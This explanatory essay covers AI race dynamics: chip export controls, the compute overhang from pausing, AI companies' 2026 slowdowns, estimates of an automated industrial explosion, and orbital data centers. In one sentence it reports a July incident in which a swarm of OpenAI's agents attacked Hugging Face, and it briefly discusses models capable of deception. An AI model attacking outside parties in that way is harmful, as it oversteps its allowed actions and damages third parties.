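Governments can compete by denying chips to a rival. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Anthropic, which supports such controls, argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Governments can also restrict access to finished models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

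We can estimate how far behind a shortage of chips should leave a follower. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly fourfold a year. If the follower has access to the same methods but only a fraction $f$ of the leader's compute, it reaches each level later by

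$$\frac{\ln(1/f)}{\ln 4}\ \text{years}.$$

This comes to six months with half the compute, a year with a quarter, and 20 months with a tenth.

Amodei now puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months most of the time, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. By the formula, a lag of six to 12 months would correspond to Chinese laboratories having a quarter to a half of the leaders' compute. Yet Huawei's data center in Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which would imply a lag of almost two years. But these are single sites, and Chinese companies can use several or rent chips abroad. They can also train on the outputs of American models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially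 if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

A follower that copies the leader may stay close as long as the leader publishes its methods and sells its models. It is less clear whether the follower could stay close during a software intelligence explosion inside one laboratory. At the recent pace, a one-year lag means a tenfold difference in effective compute, and during such an explosion the difference would be much larger. Export controls therefore matter most if the explosion comes soon, while the follower is still short of chips. Over ten or fifteen years, China could build its own chip industry.

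Chip controls could make a race safer or more dangerous. In the formula $s=\Delta/e$, the leader's caution $s$ can rise as its lead $\Delta$ widens, but falls as enmity $e$ grows. Denying chips to a rival widens the lead but probably also raises enmity, and if both grow by half, the leader's caution doesn't change. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while pursuing talks with China. He backs three related bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

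### The compute overhang

A common argument against pausing AI development is that it would create a compute overhang. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and when it ended, AI would improve in a sudden jump instead of gradually.

If the world's stock of AI chips has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it now stands at about 38 million H100 equivalents and will reach about 94 million in a year. Suppose laboratories stop for that year, when algorithms would otherwise have become three times as efficient. The results below set today's effective compute at 1 and assume that the largest training run always takes the same share of the stock.

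| What stops for a year | Effective compute at the end | Jump on restart | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | none | none |
| Large training runs | 7.5 | 7.5-fold | none |
| Large runs and research on algorithms | 2.5 | 2.5-fold | 6.5 months |
| Both, and chip growth falls to 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.5-fold | 9.6 months |
| Both, and the stock of chips stops growing | 1 | none | 12 months |

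The argument is strongest against a ban that covers only large training runs. Such a ban would cause no lasting delay and would replace a year of gradual progress with one large step, though training the next model would still take about three months. If research stops too, the pause causes a lasting delay of a little over half its length.

A pause could also speed up the progress that follows, because a laboratory would have more chips to run automated researchers. In Gan's model, pausing for a year at the start of the 18-month race and then resuming at full speed would delay the finish by only about five months, because the race would then take 11 months. This would shorten the most dangerous period and give people less time to react to what they saw.

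The value of a year's pause depends largely on how people use it. Gan assumes that safety research continues during a pause, and in the calibration a year of it reduces the hazard at every later stage by 64%. Nobody has measured this effect, but if the figure is even roughly right, the gain in safety is worth far more than five months of delay. If safety researchers learn little without newer models to study, the critics of pausing are right.

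In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers to come. He calls today's models a "gold mine" of such lessons. Chips would have accumulated during an early pause while researchers learned very little. Researchers would learn more during a pause now, but it would also leave more chips ready for AI that can already do much of the research.

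The overhang is smaller if chip production slows, as the lower rows of the table show. Companies buy chips, partly with borrowed money, because they expect to use them. If investors expected a pause to last for years, companies would cancel orders, but they probably wouldn't for a two-month pause. Governments could also limit how quickly training runs grow after a pause ends, which would spread out the jump. But the limit would have to apply to every laboratory, or the first one to break it would get the whole benefit of the accumulated chips.

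### What rivals did in 2026

Until this year there was little evidence on whether AI companies in a race could slow down. The new evidence points to short pauses by single companies, without any agreement that the others would follow.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

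OpenAI was the first large company to act. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes how, in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to the headline, Meta was speeding up. In a September essay, Amodei then called on the whole industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in AI research and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators.

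Rivals offered general support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match the promise on evaluators and that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

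On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In the model, if every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, so audits that led to more safety work could be worthwhile even if they didn't slow development. Also in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which can reduce misunderstanding but doesn't limit training runs.

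Most recently, on November 30, Amodei proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and, according to UA.News, is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

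The chips will too. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's stock grows by about 11% in six weeks, so a training run that starts late can be somewhat larger. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check the new one. In October, Anthropic had already described a delay of "more than a month" as a risk for investors in the documents for its stock market listing. It also released new versions of two models in November.

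Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether. He supposes that six more generations of models lie between the start of self-improvement and its critical point, so the waits would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because the older model can keep working during each wait. A 14-day wait sets progress back by seven days if the new model makes research twice as fast, and by a little over two days if it makes research 20% faster. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If each new model doubled the pace of research, that would set progress back by 30 to 45 days per generation, which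 begins to matter if generations are only a few months apart.

Amodei still rejects halting AI development entirely. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also says that evaluators at the laboratories have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A race makes those secrets more valuable, which makes it harder to carry out the checks that any joint slowdown would rely on.

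In OpenAI's statement, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, with new safeguards required at each level of capability. They suggest measuring these levels by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on that measure. Such reporting would help reveal the hidden leads that software can produce, provided that laboratories include their best internal models and not just the ones they sell.

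Slowing down has not been obviously bad for business. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it confirmed its delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Világgazdaság suggests that slower development could please shareholders, because so much of Anthropic's compute currently earns nothing. That makes pauses of a few weeks easier to afford, but we can infer little from it about a year-long pause, during which a rival might take customers. The four largest buyers of chips raised their spending plans between January and October, so any laboratory that pauses now will have more hardware available when it resumes.

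## How fast automated industry could grow on Earth

Factories can make more machines but not more people to operate them, which is one reason large economies rarely grow by more than 10% a year. If AI could do all cognitive work and control robots, factories could build the robots that run them, and physical production could grow faster and faster without human labor. This is known as an industrial explosion. It could end the shortages of chips, power and money that may slow AI, but only as quickly as an automated economy can build more of its own machines.

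### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could advise each of them in real time and reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to raise output about tenfold, based on multiplying three gains: twofold from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, threefold from running every firm as well as the best firms, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

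Tenfold is probably too high. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce couldn't double quickly. The other two gains may overlap, since the best firms probably employ better workers. Machines also limit output, so a steelworks that already runs day and night won't make six times as much steel just because its staff improve.

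In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The factories would reproduce as a network, with each making parts or machines for others until together they had built a second network, so no single robot would need to copy itself. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the initial doubling time starts from American manufacturing, which uses about \$2 of buildings and equipment to produce \$1 of value a year. If manufacturers put all that value into more buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in about two years. Running the factories day and night under AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

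The other estimate starts from a humanoid (human-shaped) robot that costs \$100,000 and does \$240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The figure is tentative, and the same appendix also gives "a few years".

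In the third stage, very small machines do the building. Small objects are quicker to make than large ones, and they can absorb materials faster relative to their weight because they have more surface area per unit of weight. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the speed of this stage. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines able to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

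### The input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has better data for the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The data come from input-output tables, in which the US government lists what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percent.

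An economy with only two industries, steelworks and machine factories, shows how the calculation works. Suppose a machine in a steelworks makes 15 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory builds 1.5 new machines a year and uses 10 tonnes of steel for each. One machine in 20 wears out every year. If the industries have 50 machines each, the steelworks make 750 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 75 new machines that the factories can build. Five of those replace worn-out machines, leaving a net gain of 70. If new machines start work at once, the growth rate is 0.70 a year and the economy doubles in $\ln 2/0.70$, or about one year. With any other split, either steel or factory capacity would go to waste and growth would be slower.

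For many industries, the same reasoning gives

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry and $g$ is the growth rate. Per unit of output, $A$ gives the goods that each industry uses up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $K$ the equipment itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest $g$ that such an economy can sustain, along with the mix of industries it requires.

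In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series of articles, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, plus one that builds robots and one that sells computing. The economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run as much as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. Binder assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. Data from other rich countries give similar results. Today's economy grows far more slowly, mainly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no workers for extra factories.

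The doubling time depends heavily on how much an automated economy would reinvest. In a standard model of how people weigh present against future consumption, it rises from 1.2 years to 2.2. Binder expects rivalry to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the second's production after two years.

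The cost of AI labor matters less, unless Binder has badly underestimated it. The calculation uses a \$30,000 robot body that earns back its price in six weeks of round-the-clock work. For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that $10^{15}$ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, which comes to about \$3,300 of data center equipment for each worker replaced. If robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the economy in Binder's calculation still doubles in just over two years with equipment run no harder than it is now. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as the central estimate, replacing one worker would take over \$3 million of equipment. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but doesn't expect the slowdown to last because the cost of running AI falls quickly.

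The tables could also miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry. One reader argues in a comment on the series that production of the most advanced chips could be the tightest limit because their supply chain is slow to expand. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the equipment and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times, but hasn't studied them in detail.

Some work may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That requires those people to have the right skills and to want the job.

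Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

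### The slow first years

The equation gives how fast an economy grows once it has the right mix of industries. Suppose in the two-industry example 10% of the machines make steel and machines, and the other 90% make consumer goods and can't switch. That 10% doubles every year, but the total number of machines takes almost three and a half years to double. The next doubling takes only a year and a half.

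The same thing happens in Binder's simulation of the American economy. Electricity generation takes about four years to double because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment, but it then takes only two years to double again. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

In Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double.

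Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand is almost unlimited. The closest precedent is wartime production. The Second World War sped up the growth of American fighter plane production from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government funding. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant can take as little as six months.

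The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went into humanoids. But reducers don't require the extreme precision of chips, and Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in production is plausible if demand is strong. They conclude that the world could clearly build 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and plausibly 5–10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

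If each robot works around the clock and does the job of four people, a year's production of ten million robots adds the equivalent of 40 million workers, only about 1% of the world's workforce. A stock of 15 million robots would have to double every year for six years to match all the world's workers. Binder's simulation is somewhat faster, reaching tens of millions of robots within a few years. The two studies are compatible because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion.

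### Energy payback and living things

A solar panel's energy payback time, $T$, is how long it must run to produce as much energy as its makers used. An economy that runs entirely on such panels can't grow faster than $1/T$. With a payback time of one year, which is typical today, its energy supply needs at least eight months to double, even if nothing else limits growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* raised this as an objection to very short doubling times.

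In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that solar power is indeed the slowest industry to copy itself. Its payback time is 1.6 years when the calculation includes everything that the panels' makers buy. An economy that ran on today's panels would double in about 17 months, compared with seven on fossil fuels. (Both figures leave out equipment that only human workers need.)

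Another reader replied that duckweed, a floating plant, also runs on sunlight and can double in a day or two, so physics doesn't require a payback time of a year. Binder tests this idea with a design for a panel that only has to last one year. It is a plastic film with two very thin light-absorbing layers, and workers or robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. One square meter weighs 100 grams, takes about 4 million joules to make and delivers 40 watts on average. Its payback time is

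$$\frac{4.08\times10^{6}\ \text{joules}}{40\ \text{watts}}\approx 102{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over a day. Batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line raise this to about ten days. After adding the factories and the time that materials spend in them, Binder concludes that such an energy system could double in ten days to a month.

Nobody has built this system. Its light-absorbing layers exist mainly in laboratories, and a catalyst in its batteries has to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Even if energy were free and nothing else changed, Binder's economy would still take five and a half months to double, down from seven, because steel and machine tools would limit its growth. For the economy to double weekly, every essential industry would have to become dozens of times faster, including robot and chip manufacturing, whose long supply chains Binder thinks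 could be harder to shorten.

Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* also disagreed about whether organisms' doubling times are a good guide to how fast industry could grow. One asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time, since a superintelligent designer might beat it. But Binder notes that the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours, can't generate electricity, hold a stable shape or carry energy over long distances. A fruit fly builds another fruit fly from food already rich in energy and the right chemicals, whereas an automated economy would have to start from rock and make thousands of different products. Organisms show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they are weak evidence that an industrial economy could match them.

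### Construction delays and regulation

A factory under construction ties up steel and machines that could otherwise be multiplying. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate $g_0$ if all new equipment worked at once, but each item has to wait $\tau$ years before it starts. In a simplified version of Binder's method, growth falls to the rate $g$ that satisfies

$$g\,e^{g\tau}=g_0.$$

If $g_0$ is 0.8 a year, output doubles in about 10 months without delays and in 17 months with a one-year delay. Binder's main results assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Even if slow permits and construction delayed every machine and building by five years, output would double in just under three years. That growth would still be far faster than any in economic history.

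Regulators could also ban automated factories. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because the factories would move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon be much richer and stronger. Local limits on data centers have so far mostly moved construction elsewhere. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, which could make democracies reluctant to hold back. Still, governments can restrain a valuable industry for decades without any formal agreement. After the 1980s, nuclear power spread much more slowly than its builders had hoped, in most rich countries at once. Automated factories would be harder to restrain because a country that allowed them could gain a decisive lead in weapons as well as cheaper goods.

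### Scarce metals and fuels

Copper is probably the most important metal that could become scarce. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and now contains about 0.5%. Each time that percentage halves, miners have to process twice as much rock for each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment by present methods would take about as much copper as people have ever mined.

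Binder estimates how much more mining equipment a larger economy would need per tonne or unit of fuel. The table shows the results relative to today.

| Resource | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | under 1.4 | under 1.4 | at most 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | under 4, with seabed mining |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3–4 |
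| Oil | 2 | not enough oil | not enough oil |

At ten times today's economy, miners would dig ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy because refiners would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Manufacturers would switch to aluminum, which makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, long before that. An aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

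Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps magnets in electric motors withstand heat, but it makes up so little of its ores that, to get enough, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths and throw most of them away. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Binder's thin solar panels would exhaust known reserves of cesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts (trillion watts). Iodine is also available from seawater at a higher price, and other designs might do without cesium.

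Oil is the one resource that would run out. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and building an economy five times as large by present methods would take 2,500–3,500 billion, so industry would have to run on electricity or make liquid fuel from coal and gas. There is enough coal for a much larger economy, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

Mining can become much more expensive without stopping growth because it makes up only about 1% of output. If mining costs tripled, total costs would rise by about 2%. Binder finds that using realistic ore grades for metals lowers the annual growth rate by about 0.02, which lengthens a ten-month doubling time by about a week.

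One reader objected that raw material prices would soar as soon as factories needed more. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used less, found substitutes or improved mining. Another reader answered that scarce land kept people poor for most of history. The modern record is more relevant to an industrial economy, but it covers a time when demand took decades to double and engineers had time to adapt. Binder allows for poorer ore but assumes that companies can open a mine about as quickly as they can build any other structure. Mines now often take many years to open, so for a while miners might not keep up with demand that doubled every year.

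### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and 1% of that is about 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times current use. Energy use would reach this level after about six doublings.

Waste heat of 1,200 terawatts, spread over the planet's surface, comes to 2.4 watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square meter and, by a common estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. The waste heat would therefore add almost 2 °C to the warming from greenhouse gases, and doubling it would add about as much again. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy rather than raw materials to limit industry on Earth, because the planet would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. Serious damage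 to the climate would begin at about a hundredth of the energy received from the Sun.

The limit applies most directly to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway, so it adds heat only where it is darker than the surface it covers, as in a bright desert. But at 40 watts per square meter, generating 1,200 terawatts from solar would take a fifth of all land. Covering all land would yield about 6,000 terawatts, which is only two or three doublings more.

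The table shows how soon a growing economy would reach these limits if its energy use rose in step with its output.

| Milestone | Growth from today | Doubling every year | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods run out of oil | 5-fold | 2.3 years | 16 days |
| Everyone could live like a wealthy American | at least 10-fold | 3.3 years | 23 days |
| Waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60-fold | 5.9 years | 41 days |
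| Solar panels cover all land | 300-fold | 8.2 years | 58 days |

With the slow start in Binder's simulation, the heat limit would be about ten years away instead of six. That leaves time to notice damage, pass laws and change fuels, while six weeks leaves almost none. Demand might also weaken before then, because meeting everyone's material wants would take far less than 60 times today's output. Growth would then continue only if somebody wanted it for another purpose. One of Binder's readers suggests an arms race, which has no natural limit.

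The heat limit also makes weekly doubling harder to reach. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper with experience, so that growth becomes twice as fast after every one to five doublings in their number. To go from yearly to weekly doubling, growth has to become 52 times as fast. If each doubling of speed takes one doubling of output, output rises 52-fold, which is just under the heat limit. If each takes three, output has to rise 140,000-fold, which is far above the limit.

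Davidson and Hadshar nevertheless calculate that robots could reach doubling times of hours or days before Earth ran out of energy for them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed in 2025, and by their calculation that number could double 30 times before the robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Power plants and steelworks can double far fewer times because the world already has so many, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment could become a bottleneck. Weekly doubling on Earth is therefore plausible mainly if AI researchers invent much faster machines before industry expands, rather than learning to make them through mass production.

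If the economy doubled every year and computing kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, only slightly faster than the current rate of about 2.5-fold. Yearly doubling would mainly prevent the slowdown that would otherwise come once spending on chips could grow only as fast as the economy.

AI chips also have more room to grow than industry as a whole. At the end of 2025 they drew about one two-thousandth of the energy people use. If AI eventually used all 1,200 terawatts, it would have about 120,000 times as much power as it had then, close to the 100,000-fold limit that Davidson and colleagues estimated for chip production. Better chips would also do more computation per watt. Heavy industry has much less to gain from efficiency, since the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires.

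## Data centers in orbit

The heat limit applies only to machines on the ground. A computer in orbit runs on sunlight that would mostly have missed the Earth, and it radiates most of its waste heat into space. Companies want to put data centers in orbit for more immediate reasons. Solar panels there can stay in sunlight almost all the time, and a satellite needs no grid connection or local approval. But a rocket has to carry every part, and nobody can repair what breaks.

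The largest plan is Starmind, SpaceX's proposed network of up to a million satellites. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, would build, launch and use the satellites itself.

### One satellite, part by part

AI1, SpaceX's first design, would supply its chips with about 120 kilowatts on average (Griessel 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*), and its solar array would peak at 250 kilowatts (New Atlas, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The example here uses a figure between the two, 175 kilowatts, so a million satellites would supply 175 gigawatts.

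Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter. If the panels convert 22% of it to electricity, the satellite needs

$$\frac{175{,}000}{0.22\times 1{,}361}\approx 584$$

square meters of them, a little over two tennis courts. Each square meter yields about 300 watts, nearly seven times the average for the same panel at a sunny site on the ground.

Sunlight is nearly constant only in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night around the planet. A satellite 550 kilometers up that circles near the equator can spend 37% of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries or has to pause. SpaceX plans to use both kinds of orbit. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes putting large data centers only in dawn-dusk orbits and using other satellites for smaller jobs close to users.

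Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. Space is cold, but a vacuum doesn't carry heat away, so the satellite can lose it only by radiation. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface at absolute temperature $T$ radiates $\epsilon\sigma T^4$ watts per square meter, where $\sigma$ is $5.67\times10^{-8}$ and $\epsilon$ is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, that gives

$$0.9\times 5.67\times10^{-8}\times 330^4\approx 605.$$

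The satellite therefore needs 289 square meters of radiating surface, or 145 square meters of panel that radiates from both faces. Heat from the Earth raises the panel area needed to perhaps 160 square meters, a little over a quarter of the area of the solar panels.

Cooler radiators have to be much larger. Saxena quotes about 13,000 square feet of radiator per megawatt, or 211 square meters for this satellite at 175 kilowatts. That is about the area two-sided panels would need at 300 kelvin (27 °C). SpaceX's design has only 110 square meters. That is enough to shed 120 kilowatts if the radiators run at about 48 °C, but to shed 175 kilowatts they would have to run at about 80 °C, which is hotter than most cooling systems for AI chips allow.

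The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, lists heat among the main challenges for orbital data centers. Musk calls the debate about radiators "bizarre", because SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites. The radiator and solar panel areas given above support Musk in principle, since the radiators are smaller than the panels. But a Starlink satellite gives off far less heat than a rack of AI chips. The International Space Station's main radiators shed about 70 kilowatts, and astronauts can repair them. Each Starmind satellite would have to shed more heat than that for years with no one on board to make repairs.

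With 175 kilowatts, the satellite could run about 97 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about one and a third racks. On December 1, Nvidia announced a computer for Starmind called Kyber Galaxy. Wall (2026) writes in *The heart of Starmind* that other companies' satellites might also use it. Radiation in orbit can corrupt calculations and gradually damage chips. Google has tested its own TPU chips against the radiation dose they would receive in five years, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026).

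Larger jobs need many satellites linked by laser. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, proposes flying 81 satellites in a cluster with a radius of one kilometer, because a laser link can carry more data over a short distance. If each satellite had 175 kilowatts of power, the cluster would have about 14 megawatts, compared with 1,037 at New Carlisle. In a laboratory test, Google's link carried 1.6 terabits a second, about a ninth of what a single Blackwell chip can exchange with its neighbors in a rack.

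Orbit is therefore better suited to running trained models than to training new ones. A large model can run on one satellite, and a signal takes only 25 to 60 milliseconds to reach low orbit and return. Orbital data centers could still support much of automated research, because the AIs doing the research would already be trained. They could run in orbit, along with any experiments small enough for one satellite, while the largest training runs stayed on the ground.

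By rough estimates, the satellite would weigh about four tonnes with parts like today's: 0.9 for the solar panels, 0.8 for the radiators, 1.8 for the computers and 0.5 for everything else. That is about 23 kilograms per kilowatt. A different design might halve that mass, for instance by building the solar cells, chips and radiators into the same panels, as *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* proposes.

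When the chips become outdated after about five years, an operator on the ground can replace just the chips, but an operator in orbit has to launch a new satellite and loses the old solar panels and radiators too.

### The launch price at which orbit breaks even

The chips for one kilowatt of computing cost about the same on the ground as in orbit. Running them on the ground for five years also requires about \$3,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the building, power equipment and cooling cost \$10,000 per kilowatt and last 15 years, five years of use adds another \$3,300. Putting the chips in orbit avoids both expenses, roughly \$7,000 in total, but adds the cost of the satellite and its launch.

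Let $b$ be the cost in dollars of the satellite without its chips, and $m$ the weight in kilograms of the complete satellite, both per kilowatt. Orbit and ground then cost the same at a launch price per kilogram of

$$p=\frac{7{,}000-b}{m}.$$

| Satellite without chips, per kilowatt | Break-even price at 10 kg per kilowatt | Break-even price at 20 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Free | \$700 | \$350 |
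| \$2,500 | \$450 | \$225 |
| \$5,000 | \$200 | \$100 |
| \$7,000 or more | never | never |

At \$5,000 per kilowatt, the 175-kilowatt satellite would cost \$875,000 without its chips, which is very cheap for a spacecraft of two to four tonnes. The break-even price of around \$200 therefore already depends on cheap mass production.

The launch price is now about 20 times as high. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at around \$70 million for up to about 17 tonnes, or roughly \$4,000 per kilogram. At that price, launching one kilowatt of computing would cost \$40,000 even with the lighter design, while the Abilene data center costs about \$33,000 per kilowatt including chips. Rick Ward, whose startup OrbitsEdge builds small computers for satellites, agrees that computing in orbit costs far more than on the ground today.

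Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think launch prices may fall to \$200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. They base this on a learning curve, which assumes the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total mass launched doubles. But the Falcon 9's list price has risen since 2022, even though SpaceX has launched far more than any competitor. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, so a high price would mainly hurt companies that don't own rockets, such as Google.

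Most of the hoped-for fall in launch costs depends on Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that on Starship's latest flight, the launch tower caught the upper stage but the booster exploded.

Musk has said that putting AI in space will make "extremely compelling sense" once launch is cheap, but cheap launch can't make computing much cheaper, because chips are most of the cost. On the figures above, a kilowatt of computing on the ground costs about \$30,000 over five years, including chips. Even if the satellite and its launch were free, orbit would save less than a quarter of that. Chip failures would offset some of that saving. If 5% of the chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, the owner loses about a ninth of the computing over five years, worth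 about \$2,600.

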